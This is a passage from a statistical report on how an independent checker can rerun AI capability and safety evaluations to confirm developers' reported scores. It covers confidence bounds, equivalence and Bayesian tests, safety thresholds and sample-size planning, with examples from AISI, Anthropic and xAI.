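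### What zero successes can rule out

When a model never succeeds, a checker usually wants to know only how high the true rate could be. A one-sided 95% bound is the rate at which a run of n failures would have a 5% chance:

(1 − θ)ⁿ = 0.05, so θ = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If every attempt fails, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true success rate is 26% for ten attempts and 7% for 40. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts approximates this limit well when there are many attempts, and gives 7.5% for 40. A checker who wants to show that the true rate is below 1% needs 299 failures in a row.

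The bound also holds for 40 different questions with one attempt each, where it limits the average true rate. For a given average, differences in difficulty only make a score of zero less likely. For example, a model certain to solve three of the questions and certain to fail the rest would have an average of 7.5%, but it could never score zero.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published results of this size. "The Last Ones" is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had each failed about ten attempts at the full budget. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate of up to 26%, so if a developer had reported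 zero for one of these models, a rerun with two successes in ten wouldn't show that anything was wrong.

### Three in ten against six in ten

In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview (a saved version from later in its development) finished the same task in 6 of 10 attempts. This was not a rerun of the April test, because the checkpoints differ, but the counts illustrate what we can learn from ten attempts per side.

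Fisher's exact test compares two such counts without using the normal curve. The two checkpoints together had nine successes in 20 attempts. If they were equally capable, every way of dividing those nine successes among the 20 attempts would be equally likely. The earlier checkpoint gets three successes or fewer in 31,060 of the 167,960 possible ways, a probability of 0.185. Including equally lopsided results in the other direction doubles this, so p = 0.37.

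Under a difference test, these results would therefore count as consistent, even though the success rate doubled and the two checkpoints were different versions of the model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes the later checkpoint as much stronger. The later run would have needed at least 9 successes in 10 to differ from the reported 3 in 10 with a p-value below 0.05, since 8 gives 0.07. No score below 3 in 10 could have been significantly different, because even 0 in 10 gives 0.21.

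AISI also counts how many steps the model completes, which can show more than whether it finished. In the April evaluation, Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. Anyone checking a result on such a task should ask the developer for the number of steps completed in each attempt.

Fisher's test suits a single task, where every attempt has the same chance of success. Pooling the worked example's attempts would again count differences in difficulty between questions as noise and give a p-value of about 0.11. To avoid this, the checker can repeatedly shuffle each question's ten results between the two runs and count how often the gap reaches eight points. Shuffling within questions leaves their difficulty unchanged.

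With one attempt per question on each side, McNemar's test makes the same comparison using only the questions where the two runs gave different results. If the model is unchanged, each such question is equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right, however hard it is. Suppose the developer's run got 12 of the 40 questions right and the checker's got 15, with six newly right and three newly wrong. The exact test's p-value is the chance of a split at least as uneven as 6 to 3 in nine coin tosses, which is 0.51. Arawjo recommends the "mid-p" version because the exact test is too conservative in small samples. This version counts only half the probability of a 6 to 3 split in either direction, which lowers the p-value to 0.34.

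Bowyer and colleagues also simulated comparisons between two models. When they gave each model its own random success rate, the usual interval for the difference had coverage far below its target in small tests. Intervals based on Fisher's test, which estimate the odds ratio (one model's odds of success divided by the other's), were too wide. With ten questions per model, 17% of them were infinitely wide. Bayesian intervals performed well for both the difference and the odds ratio. They were also the only ones that did well in small tests when both models answered the same questions.

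Two findings suggest caution in applying that last result to reruns. First, when Bowyer and colleagues set the two true rates equal, as they are when a checker reruns an unchanged model, the Bayesian and the usual paired intervals had very similar coverage. Second, Arawjo found that an older non-Bayesian method, the Bonett-Price interval, did better than Bowyer and colleagues' paired Bayesian method on worst-case coverage and false alarms. Bowyer and colleagues judged methods by coverage averaged over many true rates, while Arawjo also looked at the worst case. Both advise against the bootstrap for small tests. Arawjo's software reports no statistics for fewer than 15 results, so it would give none for AISI's ten attempts.

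### The probability that the gap is within the tolerance

A Bayesian checker can answer the question of agreement directly, by reporting the probability that the true gap is smaller than the tolerance. The calculation for two short runs takes four steps:

1. Choose a prior for each run's true rate, here a uniform one.
2. Update it. Three successes in ten give Beta(4, 8), and six in ten give Beta(7, 5).
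3. Draw a few thousand random values from each posterior and subtract them in pairs. This produces plausible values of the true gap.
4. Count the share of these that lie within the tolerance.

With a tolerance of 10 points, the probability that AISI's two results agree is 18%. There is a 79% probability that the later checkpoint's true rate is more than 10 points higher, and a 90% probability that it is higher at all. These figures are more informative than p = 0.37, which could be misread as evidence that the checkpoints are equally capable.

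However, the probability of agreement was already only 19% before either run, because two rates drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 are seldom within 10 points of each other. The 20 attempts gave useful evidence about which checkpoint was better but almost none about whether their rates agreed to within 10 points, so nearly all of the 18% comes from the prior.

In the worked example, the simplest choice is a flat prior, which treats all sizes of true gap as equally likely. The posterior is then a normal curve centred on the observed 8 points, with a standard deviation of 3.5 points. The true gap has a 72% probability of being within 10 points and a 98% probability of being within 15. The equivalence test gave p-values of 0.28 and 0.02 for the same tolerances, which are one minus these probabilities. So with a flat prior, requiring a 95% probability of agreement is practically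 the same as requiring the rerun to pass the equivalence test. The advantage of the Bayesian version is that readers who accept the prior can interpret the 72% directly as the probability that the true gap is within 10 points.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), an AISI framework for the Bayesian analysis of AI tests, instead compares the credible intervals of two models. It treats the models as equivalent if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one, and as different if the intervals don't overlap. If they overlap only partly, the result is inconclusive.

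This is a poor rule for reruns because it sets no limit on how far apart the scores can be, and noisier results pass more easily. Suppose a developer reports 3 successes in 10 and a checker gets 100 in 200. With uniform priors, the intervals are 11% to 61% and 43% to 57%, so the scores count as equivalent despite a 20-point gap. Two runs with 3 successes in 10 each would also count as equivalent, since their intervals are identical, but the probability that their true rates are within 10 points of each other is only 41%.

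### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares two explanations of the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is a gap / probability of the data if there is none

To calculate the numerator, the checker has to specify how large the gap might be if there is one. In the worked example, if a real gap would follow a normal distribution centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10 points, an observed gap of 8 points is about 3.5 times as probable as it would be if the true gap were zero. This ratio is the Bayes factor, and it multiplies the reader's prior odds that there is a real gap. A reader who was 90% sure that there was no gap should now be about 72% sure, and one who was 50% sure should now be 22% sure.

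The Bayes factor depends on that standard deviation. It falls to 2.3 at 20 points and to almost exactly 1 at 50 points, where the data favour neither explanation. The wider curve puts most of its probability on gaps of 20, 40 or 60 points, so it predicts the observed 8 points poorly. A developer could therefore weaken the evidence against the reported score by giving the alternative a large enough standard deviation.

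Short runs produce weak Bayes factors in both directions. With uniform priors, AISI's results of 3 in 10 and 6 in 10 favour a difference by a factor of only 1.2. Even if both runs had produced identical scores of 3 in 10, the data would have favoured equal rates by a factor of 2.1, below the conventional minimum of 3.

Bayes factors usually test whether the gap is exactly zero, so a checker who would accept a small gap should instead report the probability that the gap is within the tolerance.

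### Hierarchical models

HiBayES is meant for tests that are too expensive to repeat often, including those with fewer than 20 results. It uses hierarchical models, which estimate several related success rates together. Attempts are grouped by question, questions by subject area, and subject areas by test. The model estimates how much the true rates vary at each level, then moves each estimate towards the average of its group, an adjustment called partial pooling.

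A simplified calculation shows how this works for single questions in the worked example. Each question's own result gets the weight

Var(x) / (Var(x) + σ²/K) = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.024) ≈ 0.79

where Var(x) is the variance of the true rates between questions, and the developer's overall average of 30% gets the other 0.21. A question that the model solved in all five attempts therefore has an estimated true rate of 85%, not 100%. One that it never solved has an estimated rate of 6%. These are better guesses than the raw results, because some perfect scores and zeros on five attempts are luck.

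Luettgau and colleagues illustrate the method with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions, with estimated success rates of 47% and 84%. A plain average over all the questions would be close to the reasoning score because most of the questions test reasoning, but the hierarchical estimate of overall performance was midway between the two. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares such models with a bootstrap that resamples whole groups. In a test of agents, the hierarchical estimates of the benefit of extra reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data.

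Partial pooling does little for the average gap on a single test, because pulling individual questions towards the average hardly moves the average itself. It could help a checker who has rerun ten small tests, since all ten would inform the estimate of each gap, but it also makes a single false report harder to detect. Suppose the model estimates that true gaps are usually around 3 points. With ten attempts per side at a true rate of 30%, the standard error of each gap is about 20 points, so a test's own result gets a weight of only about 2%. If nine tests agree and the tenth shows a gap of 30 points, the model will estimate the tenth gap at less than one point above the average of all ten. That estimate is sensible if the tests really are alike, but a developer who misreported one score would benefit from the assumption that they are.

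### Who chooses the prior

The strongest objection to Bayesian criteria is that a developer and a checker with opposed interests can choose different priors and reach different verdicts from the same data. The table shows the probability, under different priors, that the true gap is within 10 points when the observed gap is 8 points, as in the worked example. Both sides make the stated number of attempts per question. All the priors are normal distributions except the flat one.

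| Prior for the true gap | Before the rerun | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 2 points | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 5 points | 95% | 95% | 96% | 99.8% |
| Centred on 0, standard deviation 10 points | 68% | 81% | 90% | 99.6% |
| Flat | undefined | 72% | 88% | 99.5% |
| Centred on +10, standard deviation 5 points | 50% | 68% | 86% | 99.5% |

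With five attempts, the probability of agreement ranges from 68% to near certainty, depending on the prior. A developer who used the first prior would be sure of agreement before anyone ran the test. Even the second prior, which many people would consider reasonable, gives a 95% probability before the rerun, so it meets a criterion of "at least 95% probable" with no data. A checker should therefore always publish the probability of agreement before the rerun alongside the probability after it.

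Bowyer and colleagues prefer uniform priors because they want the data alone to determine the interval. Luettgau and colleagues reply that treating every level of performance as equally likely is often unreasonable, and recommend mildly informative priors based on what the analyst already knows about similar models and tests. They also argue that a Bayesian analysis at least makes its assumptions explicit, so others can criticize them. *Not All Claims are Created Equal* (2019), a guide to statistics for language researchers, had similarly advised authors to state their priors clearly and, in most cases, justify them.

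Luettgau and colleagues' criticism of uniform priors holds for reruns. Giving the developer's and the checker's runs independent uniform priors implies an even chance that their true rates differ by more than 29 points, which is absurd for two runs of the same model on the same questions. But a prior that seems mild can also decide the result. In their coding and reasoning example, the prior on the standard deviation between subject areas makes values above about 0.2 on the log-odds scale unlikely, which is about 4 points at a success rate of 30%. Thousands of answers easily overcame this prior, as the difference between 47% and 84% shows. A checker who used the same prior for differences between two short runs would assume most of the agreement that the rerun was supposed to test.

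Basing the prior on past reruns would let a developer's good record, or the industry's, substitute for the check. In Epoch AI's eight comparisons of developers' science scores with its own, the typical gap was about 1.7 points, which would suggest something like the first prior in the table. With such a prior, the check would be least likely to catch the case that matters most, a developer who has been honest before and now misreports a dangerous capability. Under a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 points, a true gap of 15 points is practically impossible, and it would take a great deal of data to show otherwise.

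Using a range of priors addresses part of the objection. Before the rerun, the two sides can agree on a set of priors, including one that reflects the concerns of a sceptical regulator, and accept the score only if the probability of agreement is at least 95% under all of them. In the table, the score meets this standard with 100 attempts per question but not with 5 or 20. The choice of prior hardly matters when there is enough data, but when there is too little, readers can see from the spread of probabilities that the result depends mostly on the prior.

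This doesn't remove the dispute, because the two sides still have to agree on the most sceptical prior in the range, which determines the verdict. Whoever will rely on the score has to choose that prior, since a developer could choose one that makes the requirement meaningless. The checker can also report the point at which the verdict changes. In the worked example, for priors centred on zero, the probability of agreement within 10 points reaches 95% only if the prior's standard deviation is below about 4.9 points. Readers can then decide whether they were that confident in the developer before the rerun.

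## Agreement on the safety conclusion

Suppose a developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that scores 50% or more on a hacking test. A regulator then mainly wants to know whether the model scores below 50%. By this criterion, a rerun confirms a report when both runs support the same decision.

The best argument for this rule is that decisions depend on which side of the threshold the score falls, so a gap that doesn't cross the threshold doesn't affect them. The developer has often published the threshold already, so the checker doesn't have to negotiate a tolerance. A rerun can also be short if the score is far from the threshold. In the worked example, one attempt per question on each side could never show agreement within 10 points. But if the checker's 40 attempts gave 15 correct answers, and the within-question variance was 0.12 as before, the model's average on these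 questions would be below 46.5% with 95% confidence, which is enough for a 50% threshold.

The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that brings together major AI developers, similarly describes confirmation as examining how a developer carried out its assessment and whether the evidence supports the conclusions. It says that assessors who rerun tests usually choose those with results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a decision threshold.

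### One-sided bounds

A score below the threshold isn't enough, because noise could have put it there. The checker needs an upper bound for each run:

upper bound = score + 1.645 × SE

The multiplier is 1.645, as in each half of the equivalence test. A run clears the threshold if its upper bound is below the threshold. The runs agree that the model is below the threshold if both clear it.

With fixed questions, the upper bounds in the worked example are 34% for the developer's run and 42% for the checker's. With sampled questions, they are 39% and 48%.

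| Threshold | 40 fixed questions | 40 sampled questions |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Both runs clear it | Both runs clear it |
| 45% | Both runs clear it | Only the developer's run clears it |
| 40% | Only the developer's run clears it | Only the developer's run clears it |
| 35% | Only the developer's run clears it | Neither run clears it |

The rerun therefore confirms the safety conclusion at a 50% threshold, even though the difference test detected a gap. At a 45% threshold, whether it does so depends on how the checker treats the questions.

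Variation from question selection cancels in the difference between two runs on the same questions, but not when the checker compares a score with a fixed threshold. If the developer's rule concerns only these 40 questions, the smaller standard error, which excludes that variation, is still correct. But safeguards exist because of what a model could do to real systems, and the 40 questions only stand in for those, so the checker should include the variation when judging whether safeguards are needed. The same rerun may therefore need one standard error for the difference between scores and a larger one for the safety conclusion.

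When the 40 questions are treated as a sample, a rerun score of 38% would have an upper bound of about 47%, even with unlimited attempts at each question. Getting the bound below 45% would require more questions. The second run also offers little protection against an unlucky selection, because if the 40 questions are unusually hard for the model, both scores will be too low.

To show that a model is above a threshold, the checker needs the lower bound, the score minus 1.645 standard errors, to be above it. Failing to show that the model is below the threshold isn't enough. At a 40% threshold, the rerun doesn't show that the model is above or below.

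### When one mistake is worse than the other

If a checker wrongly accepts that a model is below a danger threshold, the developer may release it without safeguards it needs. If the checker wrongly withholds that verdict, the developer may pay for unnecessary safeguards or delay a release. Most people would consider the first mistake much worse.

A one-sided test can reflect this. It assumes that the model is at or above the threshold unless the data show otherwise. If the true rate is exactly at the threshold, each run has a 5% chance of wrongly placing the model below it. A regulator who finds 5% too high can ask for 1%, which raises the multiplier to 2.33. The rerun's upper bound then becomes 44% with fixed questions and 52% with sampled ones, so even at the 50% threshold, the result now depends on whether the questions are treated as fixed or sampled.

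The costs of the two mistakes imply an error rate. Let p be the probability that the model is at or above the threshold. Accepting that it is below makes sense only if

p × cost of a missed danger < (1 − p) × cost of unneeded safeguards

With a flat prior, p equals the one-sided p-value. Requiring p below 5% therefore treats a missed danger as 19 times as bad as unneeded safeguards, and requiring p below 1% treats it as 99 times as bad. Nobody can measure this ratio precisely, but anyone who uses the conventional 5% has implicitly chosen one.

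A checker can also apply unequal error rates to the gap itself. Suppose it allows a 4% false-alarm rate for under-reporting, where the developer's score is too low, and 1% for over-reporting. In the worked example, the checker would flag a rerun more than 6.1 points above the reported score or more than 8.1 points below it. The observed gap of +8 would count as a disagreement, but a gap of −8 would not. On a test of how often a model refuses harmful requests, a high score is reassuring, so the checker would swap the two error rates.

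Some developers build a similar preference into the score. For the biological tests in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported the highest score from any of several versions of the model saved during training, to estimate the upper limit of the model's capabilities. This makes the published score less likely to understate the danger.

In another example from the same card, the burden of proof was reversed. Anthropic gave half of 20 biologists with PhDs access to the model and the rest only the internet, or used a similar arrangement. It had committed in advance to treating the result as important only if the difference between the groups was statistically significant and at least some participants fully succeeded. With so few people, a real benefit from the model could easily fail to reach significance, which would make the trial look reassuring. The group with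 the model scored about twice as high, but experts didn't broadly judge any single plan highly creative or likely to succeed.

### Numerical thresholds in developers' documents

In its August 2025 risk framework, xAI (2025) set two unusually explicit conditions for deploying a model. The model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and its dishonesty rate had to be below 1 in 2 on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure to lie. xAI repeated both conditions in December, but in both versions it left out the minimum number of questions and whether each limit applies to the score itself or to an upper bound on it.

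If a model answers 3 of 100 restricted questions, its score of 3% meets the condition that the rate be below 5%, but the exact one-sided 95% upper bound is 7.6%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%, a model would have to refuse all of 59 questions, or 92 of 93. A checker would also need to know which set-up the condition applies to. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes separate tests of the model's own refusals, of the filters that screen users' questions, and of prompts designed to get round the refusals.

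Grok 4.1 came very close to the other limit. The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy* reports a dishonesty rate on MASK of 0.49 with extended reasoning and 0.46 without, up from 0.43 for Grok 4. A score of 49% from 1,000 independent answers would have an upper bound of 51.6%. Bringing that bound below 50% would take about 6,800 answers.

Anthropic's February card distinguishes rule-out tests, where a low score shows that a model lacks a dangerous capability, from rule-in tests, where a high score suggests that it has one. In statistical terms, a rule-out test needs an upper bound below the threshold, and a rule-in test needs a lower bound above it. The table compares some of the February card's thresholds with those in Anthropic's September card for Claude Mythos 5.1.

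| Test | Threshold | Result | What the score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard software tasks, February | More than 50% of 45 tasks | 21.24 tasks (47.2%) | Average, stated as over 10 trials |
| AI research tasks, February | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Weighted average across tasks |
| Long-form virology, task 1, February | Below 0.5 rules out, above 0.8 rules in | 0.79 | Best of 5 attempts |
| Virology protocol trial, February | Fewer than 1.8 critical failures out of 18 | 6.6 | Average for people using the model |
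| Virology troubleshooting, September | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.58 | Average, with a 95% interval on the chart |
| DNA synthesis screening, September | All 10 pathogens | 1 pathogen | Number that met every criterion |

In the text of both cards, Anthropic compares the score itself with the threshold and allows for uncertainty mainly in where it sets that threshold. It calls the 0.6 threshold conservative, meaning it is confident that a lower score rules out the capability. On the virology task, scores in a middle range call for further evaluation. A cautious threshold is sensible, but unless the size of the margin is stated, a checker can't tell whether it covers the noise in a short run.

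In the software test, the safety conclusion can depend on whether the questions are treated as fixed or sampled. If the score of 21.24 tasks is an average over ten attempts at each task, and about half of the total variance is sampling noise (Wang's approximation), the upper bound is 49.9% with fixed questions, just below the 50% line. With sampled questions it is about 56%, which is above the line. The number of attempts is uncertain, because ten complete passes through 45 tasks would give an average with only one decimal place, and 21.24 has two.

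### Scores close to the line

If the checker only compares each score with the threshold, two runs with nearly equal scores can count as a disagreement. A reported score of 49% and a rerun score of 51% fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold, although they would differ by only 0.6 standard errors under the worked example's design. When the true rate is exactly at the threshold, two properly conducted runs fall on opposite sides half the time.

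On Anthropic's long-form virology task, which has a rule-in threshold of 0.8, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.89, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.845 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.79. Only Opus 4.6, the newest of the three, scored below the threshold, yet Anthropic called it the company's strongest biology model to date. Anthropic sensibly described the 0.79 as being at the threshold.

One-sided bounds avoid false disagreements of this kind by leaving both runs unresolved. The cost is that a model only slightly below the line will seldom clear it. With five attempts per question, a model whose true rate is 2 points below the threshold clears it in only about 20% of runs, and two runs both clear it about 4% of the time. For one run to clear it 80% of the time would take 47 attempts per question. If the true rate were 10 points below, two would be enough. (All these figures are for fixed questions.)

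The Frontier Model Forum advises concentrating on results near a threshold. Reruns of these results matter most to the decision but are the least likely to settle it. Someone has to decide beforehand what happens if the result is unresolved. If missing a danger would be worse than a false alarm, the developer should apply the stronger safeguards until a longer run shows that the result is on the safe side of the threshold.

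### Errors far from the line

Suppose the developer reports 5%, the checker finds 35%, and the threshold is 50%. Both scores are well below the threshold, so the runs agree on the safety conclusion, but the report was almost certainly wrong. The developer may have tested a different model, set up the test badly or misstated the result, and any of these faults could affect other scores closer to a threshold.

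The size of the score also matters for the next decision. A model that scores 5% is far from needing stronger safeguards, but the successor to one that scores 35% may need them. In February, Anthropic warned that its margin for ruling out the more serious level of biological risk was narrowing. A reader who knows only that both runs were below the threshold can't tell how much margin is left.

Safety thresholds can change over time and differ between companies. In the virology protocol trial, where fewer failures mean a more capable model, Anthropic had previously treated an average below 4.5 critical failures as an important signal. After further analysis and discussions with experts, it lowered the threshold to 1.8, so a model now has to help people considerably more to reach it. The result of 6.6 was on the safe side of both thresholds, but a result of 3 would have been a concern under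 the old one and not under the new one. xAI's early *RMF Draft* (2025) suggested 15% as a possible threshold on the virology troubleshooting test where Anthropic uses the experts' 22.1%, so a score of 18% would have led to different conclusions at the two companies. A rerun that establishes the score is still useful after the threshold changes, but one that establishes only which side of the threshold the score was on may not be.

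Readers also use scores for purposes other than release decisions. The changelog in xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) lists corrections to four sets of results, including MASK, five days after the card's original date. Anyone who had used the earlier figures to compare models needed those corrections, whether or not they affected a threshold.

### Decisions that rest on several kinds of evidence

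Threshold-based agreement works best when the outcome depends on a single number, which is uncommon. According to Anthropic's February card, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision after considering all the evidence. Most of Anthropic's automated tests were no longer useful for ruling out that Claude Opus 4.6 could automate the work of a junior AI researcher, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

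Eleven of the 16 respondents thought the model was unlikely to be able to replace such a researcher within three months, even with better tools. Three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, found that they had either judged a different or easier standard or become more pessimistic on reflection, and reported the result as 0 of 16. The follow-up may have corrected real misunderstandings, but it could only lower the total because Anthropic contacted only the people who had given the more worrying answers. Rerunning the automated tests would not show whether the survey's conclusion was right. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was in a "gray zone" and prepared a report on its sabotage risks as a precaution.

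By September, Anthropic was treating its newest models as able to help people with basic training make known biological weapons, though it said it was hard to be fully confident that they could. On this basis, it gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the same chemical and biological protections as Claude Opus 5. This is reasonable when a missed danger could do serious harm, but it means that a rerun's virology score could differ from the reported one by 20 points without changing the safeguards. Anthropic describes its automated biology tests as necessary but not sufficient for assessing its most capable models. One of its criteria for AI research is whether AI has doubled the company's pace of progress for a sustained period, which an outside checker can't measure by rerunning a test.

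xAI has moved in the same direction. The framework that xAI (2026) put into effect in June no longer contains the 1-in-20 and 1-in-2 limits. It refers instead to a "margin of security", without giving its size, and to an overall judgement that takes account of how reliable the evaluations were. Even the earlier limits left room for judgement in practice. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, quotes xAI as saying that the MASK results for Grok Code Fast 1 raised no serious concerns because it didn't expect people to use this coding model widely as a general assistant. The critique objects that the published limit made no exception for a model's intended use. It also argues that the thresholds were so weak that meeting them provided little evidence of safety, in which case a rerun that confirmed compliance would provide little evidence either.

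Experts can notice a danger that a single test misses, but a conclusion based on their judgement leaves the checker without a threshold. Before the rerun, the checker can ask the developer which tests its conclusion depends on and what score on each would have changed the decision. If the developer can't name such a score, no rerun score could contradict its conclusion, and the checker should instead judge the reported score by how far it is from the rerun score.

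## How many repeated samples per question are needed

Whichever rule a checker adopts, they can calculate beforehand how many times the model should attempt each question, based on the size of the score gap that matters. Too few attempts leave the result inconclusive, and too many waste money, especially when a single attempt takes hours.

### The sample-size formula

The usual starting point is a formula that Miller published in 2024 for comparing two models, A and B, on the same n questions:

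n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

Here δ is the true gap the comparison should detect, and ω² is the part of the variance that arises because different questions are hard for different models. The two z values set the error rates. For a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, they are 1.96 and 0.84, which add up to 2.80.

An observed gap counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true gap were exactly that large, noise would push the observed gap below the cut-off half the time. To reduce these misses to 20%, the true gap has to be 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total, because a normally distributed result falls more than 0.84 standard errors below its average 20% of the time.

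Solving for δ gives the smallest detectable gap:

δ = 2.80 × √((ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

In a rerun, A and B are the same model, so ω² is zero, as the section on question selection explained. This leaves

δ = 2.80 × √((σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n)

If both sides make K attempts per question and have the same within-question variance, the required number is

K = 15.7 × σ² / (n × δ²)

where 15.7 is twice the square of 2.80.

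In Miller's example, 198 questions have true success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average within-question variance is 1/6. Miller sets ω² at 1/9. The last column below shows the results of applying the rerun formula to the same test.

| Attempts per question on each side | Smallest detectable gap between two models | Smallest detectable gap in a rerun |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.2 points | 11.5 points |
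| 10 | 7.5 points | 3.6 points |
| Unlimited | 6.6 points | 0 |

Extra attempts do much more for a rerun, because in a comparison of two models ω² remains however often they attempt the questions.

Miller's value of ω² appears to contain an arithmetic error, though it does not affect reruns. In the example, each model's true rates have a variance of 1/12 and the two sets of rates have a covariance of 1/24, so ω² should be 1/12 + 1/12 − 2/24 = 1/12. This lowers the first two figures for two models to 12.9 and 6.8 points, and the number of questions needed to detect a three-point difference from the 969 quoted earlier to about 727.

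### Attempts needed in the worked example

The table applies the formula to the 40-question test, with a within-question variance of 0.12 and equal numbers of attempts on both sides. The equivalence columns use 2.93 instead of 2.80 when the true gap is zero. If the true gap is half the tolerance, the test has to distinguish it from a limit that is only half as far away as it would be from a gap of zero.

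| Gap or tolerance | Attempts per question to detect a gap of this size | To confirm agreement within it, true gap zero | To confirm agreement within it, true gap half as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 15 points | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 10 points | 5 | 6 | 15 |
| 5 points | 19 | 21 | 60 |
| 2 points | 118 | 129 | 371 |

All these figures are for 80% power. Greater precision soon becomes impractical, since detecting a two-point gap would take 4,720 attempts on each side. If every attempt used the full six hours that Anthropic's ExploitGym test allows, each side would need more than three years of machine time.

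The last column is the safest to plan with if the checker expects a small real difference, for example because the two sides use slightly different software.

The checker also has to estimate σ² before the rerun. If the developer has published results for each attempt, the checker can calculate it from those. Otherwise, the checker can use the upper limit s(1 − s), which is 0.21 for a score of 30%. This cautious estimate leads to 9 attempts per question for a 10-point gap and 33 for a 5-point gap.

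The number of samples needed per question depends on the model as well as the test. On Anthropic's Firefox test, each model made 250 attempts. If a rerun also used 250, the smallest detectable gap between the two scores would be at most 3.5 points for Claude Mythos 5.1, which almost always succeeded, but could be as large as 12.5 points for Claude Opus 5, which succeeded about half the time.

Some tests don't need repeated attempts. When a model answers multiple-choice questions without reasoning first, Miller suggests scoring each question by the probability the model gives to the correct option. This removes sampling noise, as an unlimited number of attempts would. But it doesn't work for tests that require reasoning or tools, which include most tests of dangerous capabilities. A checker also needs access to the probabilities. Even then, if the developer sampled its answers, the reported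 score still contains sampling noise.

### The limit set by the developer's run

A longer rerun can't remove the noise in the developer's score, so even with unlimited attempts in the rerun, the smallest detectable gap is

δ = 2.80 × √(σ²_A / (n × K_A))

| Developer's attempts per question | Smallest detectable gap if the checker makes the same number | If the checker makes unlimited attempts | Smallest tolerance for confirming an unchanged model, unlimited attempts |
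|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21.7 points | 15.3 points | 16.0 points |
| 5 | 9.7 points | 6.9 points | 7.2 points |
| 10 | 6.9 points | 4.9 points | 5.1 points |
| 20 | 4.9 points | 3.4 points | 3.6 points |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 1.5 points | 1.6 points |

The last two columns again assume 80% power. If a developer makes one attempt per question on this test, a rerun is therefore fairly unlikely to contradict the reported score unless that score is wrong by 15 points or more.

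Detecting a five-point gap takes 19 attempts per question on each side when both make the same number. If the developer made 15, the checker needs 26. If the developer made only 10, the checker needs more than 160, and if the developer made 9, no number is enough. In general, the developer must have made more than half as many attempts as the equal design requires, and the checker needs many more attempts as the developer's number approaches that limit.

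A regulator who wants reruns to detect a gap of a given size therefore has to specify how many attempts per question both the developer and the checker make. The developer can add attempts later only while it still runs the same version of the model.

### More questions or more attempts

If the developer and the checker plan their runs together, the precision of the gap between their scores depends only on the total number of attempts. Forty questions with five attempts each give the same standard error as 200 questions with one attempt each, if the average within-question variance is the same.

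A checker who arrives after the developer's run can't add questions, because the developer has no results for them. The checker could rerun only some of the questions and attempt those more often, but this makes the comparison less precise. The table shows three ways to divide 200 attempts among questions in the worked example if the developer supplies its five results on each question.

| Questions rerun | Checker's attempts per question | Standard error of the gap | Smallest detectable gap |
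|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 5 | 3.5 points | 9.7 points |
| 20 | 10 | 4.2 points | 11.9 points |
| 10 | 20 | 5.5 points | 15.3 points |

Leaving out a question also discards the developer's attempts at it, which makes the developer's side of the comparison noisier. A checker with a fixed budget should normally cover every question before attempting any of them many times.

New questions help much more than repeated attempts in estimating how well a model does on similar questions in general. In Miller's example with evenly spread success rates, going from one attempt per question to two reduces the variance of a single score by a third, and going to four reduces it by half. More attempts can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions.

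Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured this limit on real data. They ran 16 models on 99 recent programming problems from the website LeetCode, five times each with two different prompts. The most that repetition can reduce the variance is by a factor of

1 + σ² / Var(x)

The median factor was 1.34, so even unlimited attempts would narrow the median model's interval by only 14%. Repetition helped so little because a model solved about 80% of the problems either in all five runs or in none. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 and note that the limit would be higher on a test with more problems of medium difficulty. In the worked example, the factor is 1 + 0.12/0.09, or 2.3, so unlimited attempts would narrow the interval by about a third.

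They also calculated the best number of attempts when each new question costs money to write and check:

K = √((σ² / Var(x)) × (cost of a question / cost of an attempt))

On their test, five attempts per problem would be best if a problem cost roughly 70 to 90 times as much as an attempt. The exact number of attempts matters little. Five attempts would give an interval only 1.3% wider than the best number would if that cost ratio were ten times higher, and 9% wider if it were ten times lower.

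Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend using two or three runs to estimate the variances and spending the rest of the budget on new problems. This is good advice for designing a test, but it doesn't apply to reruns. With five runs, sampling noise made up a median of only 6.4% of a score's variance, so it is easy to neglect when estimating general ability. When a rerun uses the same problems, however, the other 93.6% cancels out of the comparison, leaving only the sampling noise.

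New questions also contribute less than their number suggests if they resemble the old ones. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) uses a standard result from survey research, the design effect:

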